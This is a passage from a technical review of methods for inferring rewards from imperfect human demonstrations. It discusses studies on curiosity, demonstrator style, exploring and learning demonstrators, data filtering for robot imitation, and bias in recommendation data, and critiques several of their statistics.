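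The test of the method used a grid with five keys and five doors. The keys all look alike, and so do the doors. One key opens one door, which earns 100 points. Every action except waiting loses a point, so an agent can avoid losing points by waiting. The demonstrator was a script that took the leftmost key, tried it on each door from left to right, and then fetched the next key. After finding the right pair, it opened that door directly five times. The learner saw ten demonstrations in each of 200 grids.

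Hussenot and colleagues then had other scripts move through 20 new grids, and compared the learned bonus with two standard bonuses that reward novelty. The learned bonus was higher for a script that tried the keys and doors in the demonstrator's order than for scripts that used the reverse order or a random order. The novelty bonuses were about the same for all three. The learned bonus was also lower for scripts that paused, dropped the key before reaching the door, or tried to pick things up where there was no key. An agent trained with the learned bonus solved ten new grids much faster than one trained with a novelty bonus, while an agent with no bonus got stuck waiting.

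The bonus captures how the demonstrator searched, but this doesn't establish that it captures a motive. The demonstrator was a script that followed fixed rules and had no bonus of its own, so there is no true value to compare the estimate with. The bonus also mixes together everything that the stated task reward doesn't explain, including skills that the task requires, such as carrying a key to the door without dropping it. There were no human demonstrators, and Hussenot and colleagues note that few suitable recordings of people exploring exist.

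In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) removed the need to observe the task reward by inferring a history-dependent reward from expert behaviour alone. They represented this reward as a reward machine, a small set of internal states that track what has happened and determine what earns a reward next. Such a machine could represent fading curiosity, but the method infers only the total reward, without dividing it between the task and a side goal.

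### A shared task and individual styles

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, don't need to know the task reward. They compare demonstrators who do the same task in different styles, and assume that a demonstrator with style i has the reward

R_i = R_shared + α_i × R_style,i

The designer sets the weights α_i and labels each recording with its style. The method also assumes that everyone does the task nearly optimally, whatever their style.

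For each style, the learner trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations and a discriminator to estimate whether a step came from a demonstration or from the policy. The discriminator uses the reward function to make this estimate. It rates a step as more likely to come from a demonstration if the step has a high reward and the policy would rarely take it. Improving the discriminator therefore improves the reward function. The policy then learns to collect more of this reward, which makes its steps harder to distinguish from the demonstrations, and the cycle repeats.

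Chen and colleagues build on an earlier method, adversarial IRL. They add a penalty on the size of each style reward, so that the shared reward accounts for as much of the behaviour as possible.

The penalty also causes a side goal common to all demonstrators to end up in the shared reward. Suppose the task gives no points for the window, but three tea carriers like the view and value it at 3, 4 and 5 points. With equal weights of 1, a shared value of 0 with style values of 3, 4 and 5 fits their behaviour, but a shared value of 4 with style values of −1, 0 and 1 fits it equally well and incurs a much smaller penalty. The learner would infer that the window is part of the task, and that the first carrier, who likes the view, slightly dislikes it.

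Adding more carriers would help only if enough of them didn't care about the view. Everyone probably shares some side goals, such as performing for the experimenter, because the recording session causes them.

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on simulated demonstrators. In one task, 20 agents had learned to balance a pole on a cart, each in a different way. The learned task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, against 0.51 for adversarial IRL. In another task, a one-legged robot either hopped or crawled, and the correlations were 0.94 for the method and 0.89 for adversarial IRL.

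The balancing task was probably a favourable case, because some styles kept the pole leaning left and others right. If every agent had kept it leaning left, the shared reward would have favoured a left lean.

The learned style rewards were less accurate. In the balancing task, their average correlation with the true style rewards was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for adversarial IRL trained on each style separately. The reported p-value of 0.043 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.086.

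Chen and colleagues also used data from ten students, who guided a robot arm by hand to return table tennis balls with three strokes (push, slice and topspin), forehand and backhand. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot could hit 83% of balls. The algorithm learned a shared task reward that averaged 1.48 for the students' successful returns and 1.28 for the same recordings after the researchers edited them so that the return failed. This is some evidence that the shared task reward reflects whether the ball goes back over the net.

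However, the researchers assigned the strokes and kept only successful recordings that closely resembled the assigned stroke. The experiment shows that the method can separate styles that someone has already labelled, but not that it can find people's own side goals.

### Demonstrators who are still exploring

People who don't yet know which option is best have to try several, and a learner that takes every choice literally would mistake the early attempts for preferences. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) shows that a learner can infer how good each option is from these attempts if it knows how the demonstrator explores.

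The setting is the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. Each option gives a random payout with an unknown average, and the demonstrator chooses one option at a time. The learner sees the choices but not the payouts. An expert who always chose the best option would reveal which one it was, but not how much worse the others were. A demonstrator who is still exploring also reveals when they stopped choosing each of the others.

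One exploration rule works as follows. With two machines, the demonstrator alternates between them and drops one when its average payout falls far enough behind. If the demonstrator plans to make T choices and has tried each machine n times, the required difference is

2 × √(2 ln T / n)

This difference shrinks as n grows because the averages become more reliable. Suppose payouts lie between 0 and 1 and T is 10,000. If the demonstrator drops a machine after 200 tries, the learner can infer, without seeing any payouts, that it pays about 0.61 less per try than the other. If the demonstrator drops it after 800 tries, the inferred difference is about 0.30.

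Guo and colleagues measure exploration by regret, the total reward the demonstrator loses by not choosing the best option from the start. With two options, the error in the learner's estimate is roughly proportional to

√(difference between the options / regret)

The error is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the regret, so quadrupling the regret halves the error. Guo and colleagues prove that their methods achieve this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for two families of exploration rules, and that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. A demonstrator who finds the best option quickly is less useful to the learner than one who takes longer.

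This doesn't hold for every way of exploring. If the demonstrator chooses at random for a fixed period and then sticks with the best machine, the length of that period doesn't depend on the payouts, so the choices reveal which machine seemed best but not by how much. Even where it does hold, the learner needs the exploration rule and its constants as well as the number of times the demonstrator tried each machine. With the rule but not the constants, it can still infer, for example, that one machine falls twice as far short of the best as another.

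In simulations with two options, the squared error fell in proportion to the regret, as the theory predicts. Guo and colleagues also tested up to 20 ways of charging a battery, using battery lifetimes based partly on real experiments. An algorithm chose which method to try next, and the learner's estimates improved as the record of choices grew.

The method accounts for exploration that helps the demonstrator find the best machine, but it would misinterpret someone who keeps trying the worse machine because they enjoy variety. If that person takes 800 tries to drop a machine that the rule would have dropped after 200, the method infers a difference of 0.30 instead of 0.61. It therefore overrates the worse machine, though by less than the literal learner does.

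*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) relaxes the main requirement, that the learner know the demonstrator's exact rule. The learner only has to know that the rule is one whose average regret approaches zero over time. However, the learner then recovers the demonstrator's beliefs about the rewards, which may be biased. For example, a demonstrator who tried the better machine twice and lost both times may believe it is the worse one. According to the study, another learner can still use such beliefs to construct a better policy than the demonstrator's.

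### Demonstrators who are still learning

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) extends this idea to tasks with several steps. The simulated demonstrator starts with no preference among actions, updates its estimates after each attempt, and uses its current estimates to make Boltzmann choices. For every candidate reward, the learner calculates what the demonstrator would have learned from each attempt and how likely its next actions would then be. It then applies Bayes' rule to these probabilities to get a posterior over rewards.

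Their simplest example has two buttons, each of which gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. An expert knows that the buttons are equivalent and presses either one, so their choice doesn't reveal which fruit they prefer. A beginner who presses the first button and gets an apple will tend to press it again if they like apples, and switch if they don't. If the preferred fruit is worth 1 point, the other is worth −1 and β is 1, the chance of pressing the same button again is 73% for a beginner who likes apples and 27% for one who doesn't. One repeated press is therefore evidence that the beginner likes apples, with a likelihood ratio of 2.7 to 1.

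Giles and Chan then built a small environment where an expert would behave the same way under all four candidate rewards. The learner could infer nothing about the reward from watching the expert, but became nearly certain of the true reward after watching a beginner.

In a five-by-five grid with 25 candidate rewards, the beginner could be more informative about the reward when both demonstrators made many errors (β = 2), but the expert was more informative when they made few (β = 10). In small random environments, a single attempt by a beginner revealed less than one by an expert, but a series of attempts revealed more. This was because the expert's attempts kept providing information about the same choice, while the beginner's changes in behaviour showed how they felt about each new outcome.

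*Human irrationality* reports a similar effect for other departures from ideal behaviour. In a simulated driving task, a car that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever its reward. A car that planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if it valued speed highly enough, and otherwise merged. The learner knew how far ahead each car planned and tried to infer which of four possible rewards the car had. The seven-step car's behaviour gave almost no information about the reward, while the three-step car's gave about half the information needed to identify it.

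In all these cases, the deviation is informative because it depends on the reward. A beginner gives up on an option sooner if it is worse, and a short-sighted driver overtakes only if speed matters enough. By contrast, if a person looks out of the window on every trip, whatever they are carrying, modelling that curiosity can prevent an error but adds no information about the task.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes weaker assumptions about how beginners learn than an earlier bandit study, which assumed that they were noisily optimal or chose greedily.

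### Agents trained to teach and to interpret teaching

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* trained artificial teachers and learners, using simulated robots that arrange three blocks. There were 35 possible goals, including stacks and pyramids. Suppose the red and green blocks are together, the blue block is further away, and the goal is to put the blue block next to the green one. An ordinary teacher might move the blue block over to the other two, but the learner could think the goal was to put it next to the red one. A clearer teacher moves the green block away from the red one and over to the blue one.

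The researchers trained the clearer teacher by giving it an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from its own demonstration. It inferred the goal with Bayes' rule, using its own policy as the model of behaviour. In 500 situations where one demonstration could fit two goals, 64% of the ordinary teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous, compared with 9% of the clearer teacher's.

The learner inferred the goal of each demonstration in the same way, and the teacher told it whether it was right. A pragmatic version of the learner also earned a reward for making its own goals recognisable. The table gives the share of goals each learner inferred correctly after training with 100 demonstrations per goal.

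| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher | 31% | 61% |
| Clearer teacher | 50% | 69% |

With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the differences were smaller, and the figures ranged from 75% to 85%.

The pragmatic learner did much better even with the ordinary teacher, so its advantage can't come mainly from interpreting teaching. It has no model of the teacher and interprets demonstrations by estimating when it would have acted that way itself. The extra training makes its own behaviour less ambiguous. These results therefore have little bearing on whether a robot should assume that it is being taught. The teacher and learner also had similar policies and training, which makes inference easier than it would be with a human teacher.

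### Learning a demonstrator's biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tried to use a neural network to learn the demonstrator's planner, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour. The network takes a grid map and a reward function and predicts what the demonstrator will do.

The first version needs some tasks with known rewards. It trains the network on 7,000 such tasks, then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward in 1,000 other tasks until the predictions match the demonstrator's behaviour. The second version needs no known rewards. It first trains the network on simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrator's behaviour.

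The researchers simulated 12 demonstrators, using six types of planner, each with and without random errors. One type planned optimally, and the other five were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation in one of two ways. To score an inferred reward, the researchers had an agent plan with it and measured how much of the maximum true reward the agent collected.

The average was 89.5% with known rewards for some tasks and about 86% without them. The same kind of network reached 79.7% when it assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator and 67.0% when it assumed an optimal one. The version without known rewards needed the assumption that people are close to optimal. Without the initial training on optimal agents, its score fell to about zero.

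The paper concludes that the gain from learning biases was small compared with the loss from using a neural network to plan. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning method scored 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%.

The full results are more favourable to the network. The exact method, which assumed an optimal demonstrator, averaged 96% with demonstrators who made no random errors but only 48% with those who did. The network averaged 87% with the first group and 92% with the second. An exact method that allowed for random errors might have beaten both, but the experiment didn't include one.

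These demonstrators had biases but no side goals. In principle, the version with known rewards could also learn side goals. If a person visits the window during errands whose purpose the designer knows, the network can learn this habit, and the learner need not add the window to the reward for the next errand. This requires the person to behave the same way in both settings. People may not, because in Chu and Schulz's experiments children went straight to the stickers when helping but often took a detour when playing.

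*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to infer the reward directly from behaviour, however suboptimal, without a separate planner. It still needs training examples with known rewards. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) keeps an explicit model of how people plan and takes attention into account when estimating a person's biases from their behaviour.

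### Instructions, language models and goals

A language model can provide some of the background knowledge that human observers use. In *Masked IRL* (2025), the learner gets demonstrations and a natural-language instruction. A language model marks which parts of the recorded situation are irrelevant to the instruction. Training then penalises the learner if its reward changes when only those parts change. If the instruction is vague, the language model uses the demonstrations to clarify it.

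A language model given the instruction "bring the tea to the table" would probably mark the distance to the window as irrelevant. The learner would then ignore the detour without determining whether the person was curious, bored or showing off. But if the tea had to cool by the window and the instruction didn't mention it, the learner would ignore part of the task. The approach therefore requires a complete instruction instead of an estimate of the demonstrator's motives.

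*GIFT* (2026) has a language model infer the intent behind demonstrations, so that a robot can apply it to new objects. In one task, the robot learns to put away valuables from an example with a diamond ring, and should then treat a paper ring as irrelevant. In two tasks with a real robot arm, the method worked about as well as in simulation. It is probably weakest when the demonstrator's purpose is unusual. For example, if the paper ring is a present from the owner's daughter, the most plausible guess, that it isn't valuable, is wrong.

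Another way to prevent the learner from rewarding a detour is to restrict the rewards it considers. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, point out that someone who flies for six hours to attend a three-hour wedding doesn't enjoy flights twice as much as weddings. Their agent sets itself goals and practises reaching them. It then watches a single demonstration, infers which goal the demonstrator was trying to reach, and pursues that goal. The inference accounts for some goals being harder to reach than others. On standard simulated tasks, the method outperformed earlier methods that imitate a single demonstration without further training.

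Every candidate reward is a final situation, so the learner can't make a stop at the window part of the reward just because the person stopped there. The learner can still represent the need to cool the tea if the recording includes the tea's temperature, because "cool tea on the table" is also a final situation. It couldn't represent a task where the route matters, such as walking round a rug, unless the recorded state included whether the person had stepped on the rug.

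### What happens when the motive model is wrong

Most of these methods need information about the demonstrator that a designer may lack or get wrong. The table compares the six older designs in this respect.

| Design | Motive or behaviour it handles | Extra information it needs | Demonstrators in the tests | Likely failure if the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hussenot and colleagues | Any motive, including one that changes with experience | The task reward | Scripted | Errors in the stated task reward become part of the bonus |
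| Chen and colleagues | Individual style | A style label for each recording, and weights | Simulated agents and ten people | A side goal that everyone shares becomes part of the task |
| Guo and colleagues | Exploration to find the best option | The exploration rule | Simulated | Options that people try for fun look too good |
| Giles and Chan | Learning the task | The learning rule and initial estimates | Simulated | The learner does little better than guessing |
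| *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* | Teaching | A list of goals, and feedback on each guess | Simulated | The learner misreads a teacher who acts differently from itself |
| *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* | Systematic planning errors | Tasks with known rewards, or demonstrators who are close to optimal | Simulated | The inferred reward can be almost worthless |

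Giles and Chan measured the effect of using a wrong model of the demonstrator. They used 25 candidate rewards, so a uniform guess gives the true one a probability of 4%. When the learner treated a beginner as an expert, or an expert as a beginner, it gave the true reward a probability only slightly above 4% after 181 attempts. It usually did much better when it correctly modeled the demonstrator as learning but used the wrong value for one setting of the learning rule. For a demonstrator in the middle of the range, it gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% across most of the assumed values.

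The simulations in *Human irrationality* support the same conclusion. A learner that used the Boltzmann model for a systematically biased person could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that used the Boltzmann model. Even assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness was better than assuming none. Similarly, in the window calculation for curiosity, a learner that misjudged how far the bonus had faded still favoured the right explanation.

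So identifying the right kind of motive probably matters more for a designer than estimating its exact strength. But these tests are easier than real cases because each simulated person had only one bias at a time. Real demonstrators may be curious at first and bored later, and a learner that models only curiosity would use the wrong kind of model for part of the session.

Giles and Chan also found that a learner with the wrong model did worst on the beginner's earliest attempts. If it assumed the demonstrator was an expert, its inferences improved as the beginner settled into a stable way of doing the task. They take this as support for the common approach of letting people practise before recording begins, which requires no model of learning. Practice should also reduce curiosity, but it risks introducing boredom and habit.

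## Audits of recorded demonstrations

The algorithms described so far need facts about the demonstrator that most real datasets lack, such as a style label or an exploration rule. A typical recording contains what a person saw and did, but not what instructions they had, who was watching or how bored they were. An audit of such recordings can show that people systematically depart from the task and that a learner picks up the departure, but it can rarely establish the motive.

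### Comparing human play with curious agents

Video games are a convenient place to look for side goals because the score is an exact measure of the task reward. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) compared recordings of people playing three Atari games and Minecraft with recordings of artificial agents. Some agents had learned to maximise the score, some to satisfy a form of curiosity, and some to do both. One pressed buttons at random and one did nothing. The study used seven agents in each Atari game and five in Minecraft, making 26 agent-game pairs.

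To measure how closely an agent resembled the people, the researchers shrank every screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, so that similar screens counted as the same one. They then calculated

overlap = different screens that both the people and the agent saw / different screens that either saw

This compares where the players went in the game, not which buttons they pressed.

Across the 26 pairings, overlap with people had a correlation of 0.67 with the score, 0.89 with input entropy, 0.79 with information gain and 0.66 with empowerment. Input entropy is high when an agent sees many different screens about equally often. Information gain measures how much the agent could have learned about which screen follows which action. Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions influence what it sees next.

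Matusch and colleagues recommend such measures over task rewards for designing agents that behave like human players. If people's play resembles exploration more than score-seeking, a literal learner trained on it would treat some of the exploration as part of the task. But the evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest.

An agent can resemble people more just by seeing more screens, whatever it is trying to do. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the highest overlap any agent had with the people was 0.37%. When overlap is that low, a new screen raises it if there is more than about a 0.4% chance that the people saw that screen too. The agent that pressed buttons at random had an overlap of 0.31%, about twice that of the agent trained only on the score (0.15%).

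The agent that did nothing is also a problem, because one extreme case can strengthen a correlation a lot. This agent saw few screens, scored no points and hardly overlapped with people. The paper gives the values for every agent, so readers can recalculate the correlations without this agent.

| Game | Entropy and overlap, all agents | Entropy and overlap, without the idle agent | Score and overlap, all agents | Score and overlap, without the idle agent |
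|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Seaquest | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

Without the idle agent, the average over these three games is 0.49 for entropy and 0.57 for the score, so the advantage of entropy disappears. The Minecraft overlaps are too heavily rounded for the same calculation. Six agents per game are too few to show whether entropy or the score is the better guide.

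Matusch and colleagues also measured similarity with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares probability distributions. The correlation was then 0.77 for entropy and only 0.26 for the score. This favours exploration more strongly, but nothing suggests that they left out the idle agent here.

They also acknowledge that they don't know what instructions the human players had. This gap matters more for reward inference than the choice of measure, because if the experimenters had asked the players to look around, exploring would have been the task rather than a side goal.

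### Play without a task

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* by recording the players themselves. They had 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults play Crafter, a simple relative of Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. The players learned how the controller worked but had no goal and saw no score. Children still took over 1,300 actions on average, and adults over 2,700.

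Adults who got further in the game, for example by making more tools, also had higher entropy, information gain and empowerment. In children this held for entropy and empowerment but not for information gain. The coverage problem applies here too, because the researchers counted the player's inventory as part of the state, so making more tools automatically means reaching more states. Total empowerment is a sum over states, so it also tends to grow with the number of states a player reaches. The correlations are consistent with a desire for empowerment, but also with simply liking to make tools.

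The recordings of speech are more promising. Ten children and twelve adults talked to themselves enough for the researchers to analyse, and 21% of the children's remarks and 10% of the adults' expressed a goal, such as "I need meat!" Children who voiced more goals also achieved more per game (a correlation of 0.80), but ten children provide only weak evidence, and Lidayan and colleagues note that the causation could run either way. The content of the remarks matters more for a reward learner, because it can show why a child acted. A child who walks towards a cow might want food or might want to see what happens, and a remark at the time can show which.

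A much larger dataset comes from Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which players start with earth, fire, water and air and combine two elements at a time to make new ones. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analyses about 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 anonymous players. It measures an element's empowerment by the number of other elements it can help to make. Combining life with clay makes a human, which leads to 83 further elements, while life and space make an alien, which leads to one.

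The players didn't know these numbers, so Brändle and colleagues trained neural networks on parts of the game to approximate what a person might guess from the meaning of the words. They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead. Players favoured combinations with higher predicted empowerment (a regression coefficient of 0.38) and elements they had used less often (0.22). They were also more likely to keep playing after making an empowering element. The preference for empowerment remained, though much smaller (0.08), when the researchers compared successful attempts only with other successes and failures only with other failures.

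This is good evidence of what players did, but their motive is less certain. Brändle and colleagues interpret it as an intrinsic drive for empowerment, but a player who only wanted to collect as many elements as possible would also benefit from making a human early. As with the spot by the window, a choice can be valuable in itself or as a step towards something else.

In two smaller experiments, people's behaviour did not track their incentives. In the first, the researchers paid 97 people to make new elements in a version of the game built for the study. Empowerment predicted their choices about as well (0.30) as it predicted those of the unpaid players online. In the second, another 98 people got the same pay for playing a version with scrambled pictures and meaningless names. These players showed no preference for empowerment, presumably because they could not guess which elements would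 be useful.

The online players also tended to reuse elements they had just used. Brändle and colleagues attribute part of this to the interface, which leaves an element in the play area after a failed attempt. The tendency was weaker but still present in the version for paid players, which had no play area. A literal learner would infer that players liked the elements they reused.

### Robot operators: skill, pace and style

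Robot demonstrations usually come from people who steer an arm remotely. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues had six operators each record 50 demonstrations per task on several simulated tasks. They labelled two operators "better", two "okay" and two "worse", according to experience. The dataset, robomimic, is now a standard one for studying demonstrations of uneven quality.

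The table shows how often a robot put a square nut on a rod after learning from different operators. Both algorithms copy actions without inferring a reward, but one also uses information from earlier in the attempt.

| Operators in the training data | Number of demonstrations | Copying without memory | Copying with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 22% | 39% |
| Better | 100 | 59% | 66% |
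| Okay and better | 200 | 57% | 74% |
| All six | 300 | 53% | 78% |

A designer who kept only the best operators' demonstrations would gain about 6 points with the algorithm that has no memory, a difference small enough to be chance, and lose 12 points with the one that has memory. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that memory helps because people's next movement depends on what they have just done as well as on what is in front of them. That would be true both of someone recovering from a missed grasp and of someone whose curiosity has faded, but the labels describe only skill.

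Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, found that the worse operators also took longer, with demonstrations of the nut task lasting 1.93 times as long on average. Missed grasps don't account for all of the extra time, because even when an operator never lost hold of the nut, the time from grasp to goal was 1.74 times as long. The rest could reflect caution, inexperience or inattention. Robots that learned from these operators were similarly slow, taking 1.95 times as long.

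How much a demonstrator's slow pace matters depends on the time limit that defines the task. Robots that learned from 100 demonstrations by the worse operators succeeded on 35% of attempts within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds. Those that learned from the better operators improved only from 55% to 57%, so most of the gap at 25 seconds came from robots finishing late. On an easier task, moving a can, extra time closed much less of the gap. A reward learner would also have to determine whether a slow demonstrator was unskilled or didn't mind taking time, because either could explain the pace.

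The most direct evidence of style comes from mixing different operators' demonstrations. Guo, Ren and colleagues compared robots that learned from better or worse operators alone, and estimated that a worse operator's demonstration of the nut task was worth 1/1.55, or 0.65, of a better operator's under the 25-second limit. The average demonstration in an even mixture should therefore be worth 0.82, and a designer should need 1.22 times as many as from the better operators alone. The mixture required 13% more than that, and allowing the robot more time made no difference. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, robots trained on the mixture succeeded less often (47%) than robots trained only on the worse operators' demonstrations (52%).

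Poor skill can't explain that result, since half the demonstrations in the mixture came from better operators. The same thing happened when the researchers combined demonstrations from the two better operators. With 40 demonstrations, robots that learned from just one of them did better than a robot that learned from both. The difference in log-odds was 0.60, enough to raise a success rate from 50% to about 65%. The two competent operators apparently did the task in ways that don't combine well. The data can't show whether this was due to habit, taste or a different idea of what is safe. Large collections such as DROID also pool many operators, so they may well have the same problem.

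### What filtering removes

If some demonstrations harm the learner, a designer can try to find and delete them. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, do this without judging the demonstrations by eye. They first train a robot on all of them and record a set of trial runs, each of which counts as 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. For every demonstration, they then estimate how much it contributed to the robot's choice of actions in each run:

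score of a demonstration = average over runs of (outcome × the demonstration's influence on the actions in that run)

A demonstration gets a low score if it mainly encouraged actions that the robot took in failed runs. The designer removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations and retrains the robot. The influence estimate approximates the effect of giving one demonstration slightly more weight in training, so the designer doesn't have to retrain the robot once for each demonstration.

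The method for choosing data worked well on three tasks with a real robot arm, each with 25 test runs. In one task, the robot had to learn to tie a rope in a figure of eight from demonstrations of mixed quality. The method improved success on this task by 38% on average, and the demonstrations it removed were mostly clumsy ones.

In the other two tasks, curation removed something else. People had shown the robot how to tuck a bin under a shelf, either by sliding it or by picking it up. Sliding demonstrations outnumbered the others two to one. They were good demonstrations for the original bin, but the researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable. Before curation, the robot always slid the bin and always failed. After curation, it picked the bin up more often and succeeded on 84 to 88% of attempts.

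In the third task, the robot pulled a book off a shelf, and the background colour happened to correlate with one way of pulling. The robot had learned to rely on the colour. Removing the demonstrations that encouraged this raised its success rate from 44% to 84%.

The filter removes a side goal only if the side goal causes failures under the test conditions. Suppose success means that the tea reaches the table. If the robot detours past the window on every run but never spills anything, every run succeeds, and the demonstrations that taught it the detour get good scores. Under a strict time limit, the detour would cause failures and the same demonstrations would get bad scores. The designer needs to know some of what reward inference is supposed to discover about the task in order to write the test.

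Filters that select for quality have a different weakness, since they can favor predictable behavior over good behavior. One method that Agia and colleagues tested favors demonstrations that are varied as a set but individually predictable. In the bin task it wrongly rated the more variable pick-up demonstrations as poor, and the robot trained on its selection kept sliding the bin. A filter like this might remove the detours of a bored person who goes somewhere different each time, but it would probably keep a habitual walk to the window because that is very predictable.

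Filtering can also hurt performance. On robomimic's nut task, removing almost any demonstrations made the robot worse, while for lifting a cube, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough. A designer who deletes every recording with a detour may lose useful information about how to hold a cup.

### Choices made in a hurry

The largest collections of recorded behaviour come from websites, which use people's past choices to decide what to show them next. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automating Automaticity* that algorithms built on these choices go wrong most when people choose automatically. They studied one automatic influence on choice, the tendency to favour people of one's own group.

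In a laboratory version, 981 people each chose four films from a list. Every film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose name suggested a race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a name carried no information about the film. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, while others had five minutes and a fast clock that counted milliseconds.

People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested their own group, and people in a hurry were 3.1 points more likely. If the two estimates are about equally precise, the 1.7-point difference is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be chance. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the preference was 0.8 points among those with plenty of time and 0.5 among those in a hurry, and neither was statistically significant.

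Agan and colleagues then trained a recommendation algorithm on each set of choices. When trained on hurried choices, it ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the others in the first experiment and 3.3 places higher in the second. When trained on unhurried choices, it ranked them about 1 and 1.9 places higher. They explain that an algorithm averages over many individual choices, which removes noise and makes a small bias easier to see. This is correct, but an algorithm trained on one sample can also pick up chance patterns in that sample, and people in the second experiment showed no sign of being more biased when they hurried. Agan (2025) has since registered further online experiments on the question.

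The researchers also audited Facebook. They asked 662 users in the United States to share their screens and rate how much they wanted to see each of the first 60 posts in their News Feed. Posts by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher than other posts the user wanted to see just as much. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. They found no such difference in People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends. In a survey, users said they think more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post.

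This pattern fits the theory, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and Facebook's method is not public. The controls for preference also differed. Users rated how much they wanted to see each post, but for each possible friend they rated how familiar the person was, which is not the same as wanting to add them.

A smaller part of the audit compares stated wishes with behaviour more directly. Of the ten posts that users said they most wanted, 45% came from their own group, compared with 51% of the first ten that Facebook showed them and 60% of the last ten they had liked or commented on. If the users' ratings are honest, a literal learner trained only on the likes and comments would overestimate how much these users care about group. It would also learn partly from its own earlier rankings, since people can only react to posts they see.

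### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) generalise the argument in *The Inversion Problem*. Many algorithms predict behaviour when the designer wants to know a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement. The designer has to infer the mental state from the behaviour, which requires a theory of how the mental state produces the behaviour. They call this an inversion problem and compare it to sonar, where interpreting the echoes requires knowing the physics of sound in water.

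Their example is a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist crisps and has been buying small bags to limit the habit. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders bigger ones. Its predictions of what the owner will eat are accurate and would improve with more data, but the owner ends up eating more crisps than they want. In the window calculation, extra trips also made the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

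The same difficulty arises when an algorithm learns from experts. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, and say that, as far as they know, developers who automate medical judgements typically don't record how long the doctor had been working. They also point out that baseball umpires apply a strike zone that is shorter, wider and rounder than the rectangle defined in the rulebook, so a robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the umpires' zone instead of the official one.

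Stop signs pose a similar problem for a car that learns from drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers stop completely at one sign in five and roll slowly through the rest. A literal learner using the Boltzmann model with β = 1 would infer that rolling through is worth ln 4 (about 1.4) points more than stopping. The drivers may be in a hurry, may have checked that the road is clear, or may no longer notice that they are not stopping. A developer can require a full stop without working out the motive because this task, like calling the strike zone, has a written rule, which few household tasks have.

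Both groups of researchers propose ways to correct for automatic choices. A company could ask a small sample of users what they want and compare the answers with their clicks. It could then estimate how far clicks depart from wishes for each type of content and adjust the rankings for everyone else. Search engine developers have already done something comparable, using eye-tracking studies to correct for people's tendency to click on results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down.

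When no survey exists, Agan and colleagues suggest comparing a more automatic behaviour, such as clicking, with a more deliberate one, such as commenting. This shows how much the bias differs between the two, but not how much of it remains in the comments. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolating beyond the observed range requires a mathematical model of automatic behaviour, and that psychologists have mostly not built such models. The algorithms that estimate a demonstrator's biases are attempts at such a model.

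### What a dataset would need to record

The datasets above differ a good deal in how much they reveal about the circumstances of the behaviour.

| Recordings | Circumstances on record | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Human play used by Matusch and colleagues | The game's score | What instructions the players had |
| Little Alchemy 2 | Every attempt in order, by unpaid players | Why people played and why they stopped |
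| Crafter | Absence of a set goal, every action in order, experience with Minecraft, and the speech of people who agreed to it | How the same people would play with a goal |
| robomimic | Each operator's skill group | Whether slow operators were careful, distracted or unskilled |
| Film choices collected by Agan and colleagues | Time allowed, with names assigned at random | People's reasons for each choice |
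| Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues | Users' ratings of each post | How Facebook used their past behaviour |

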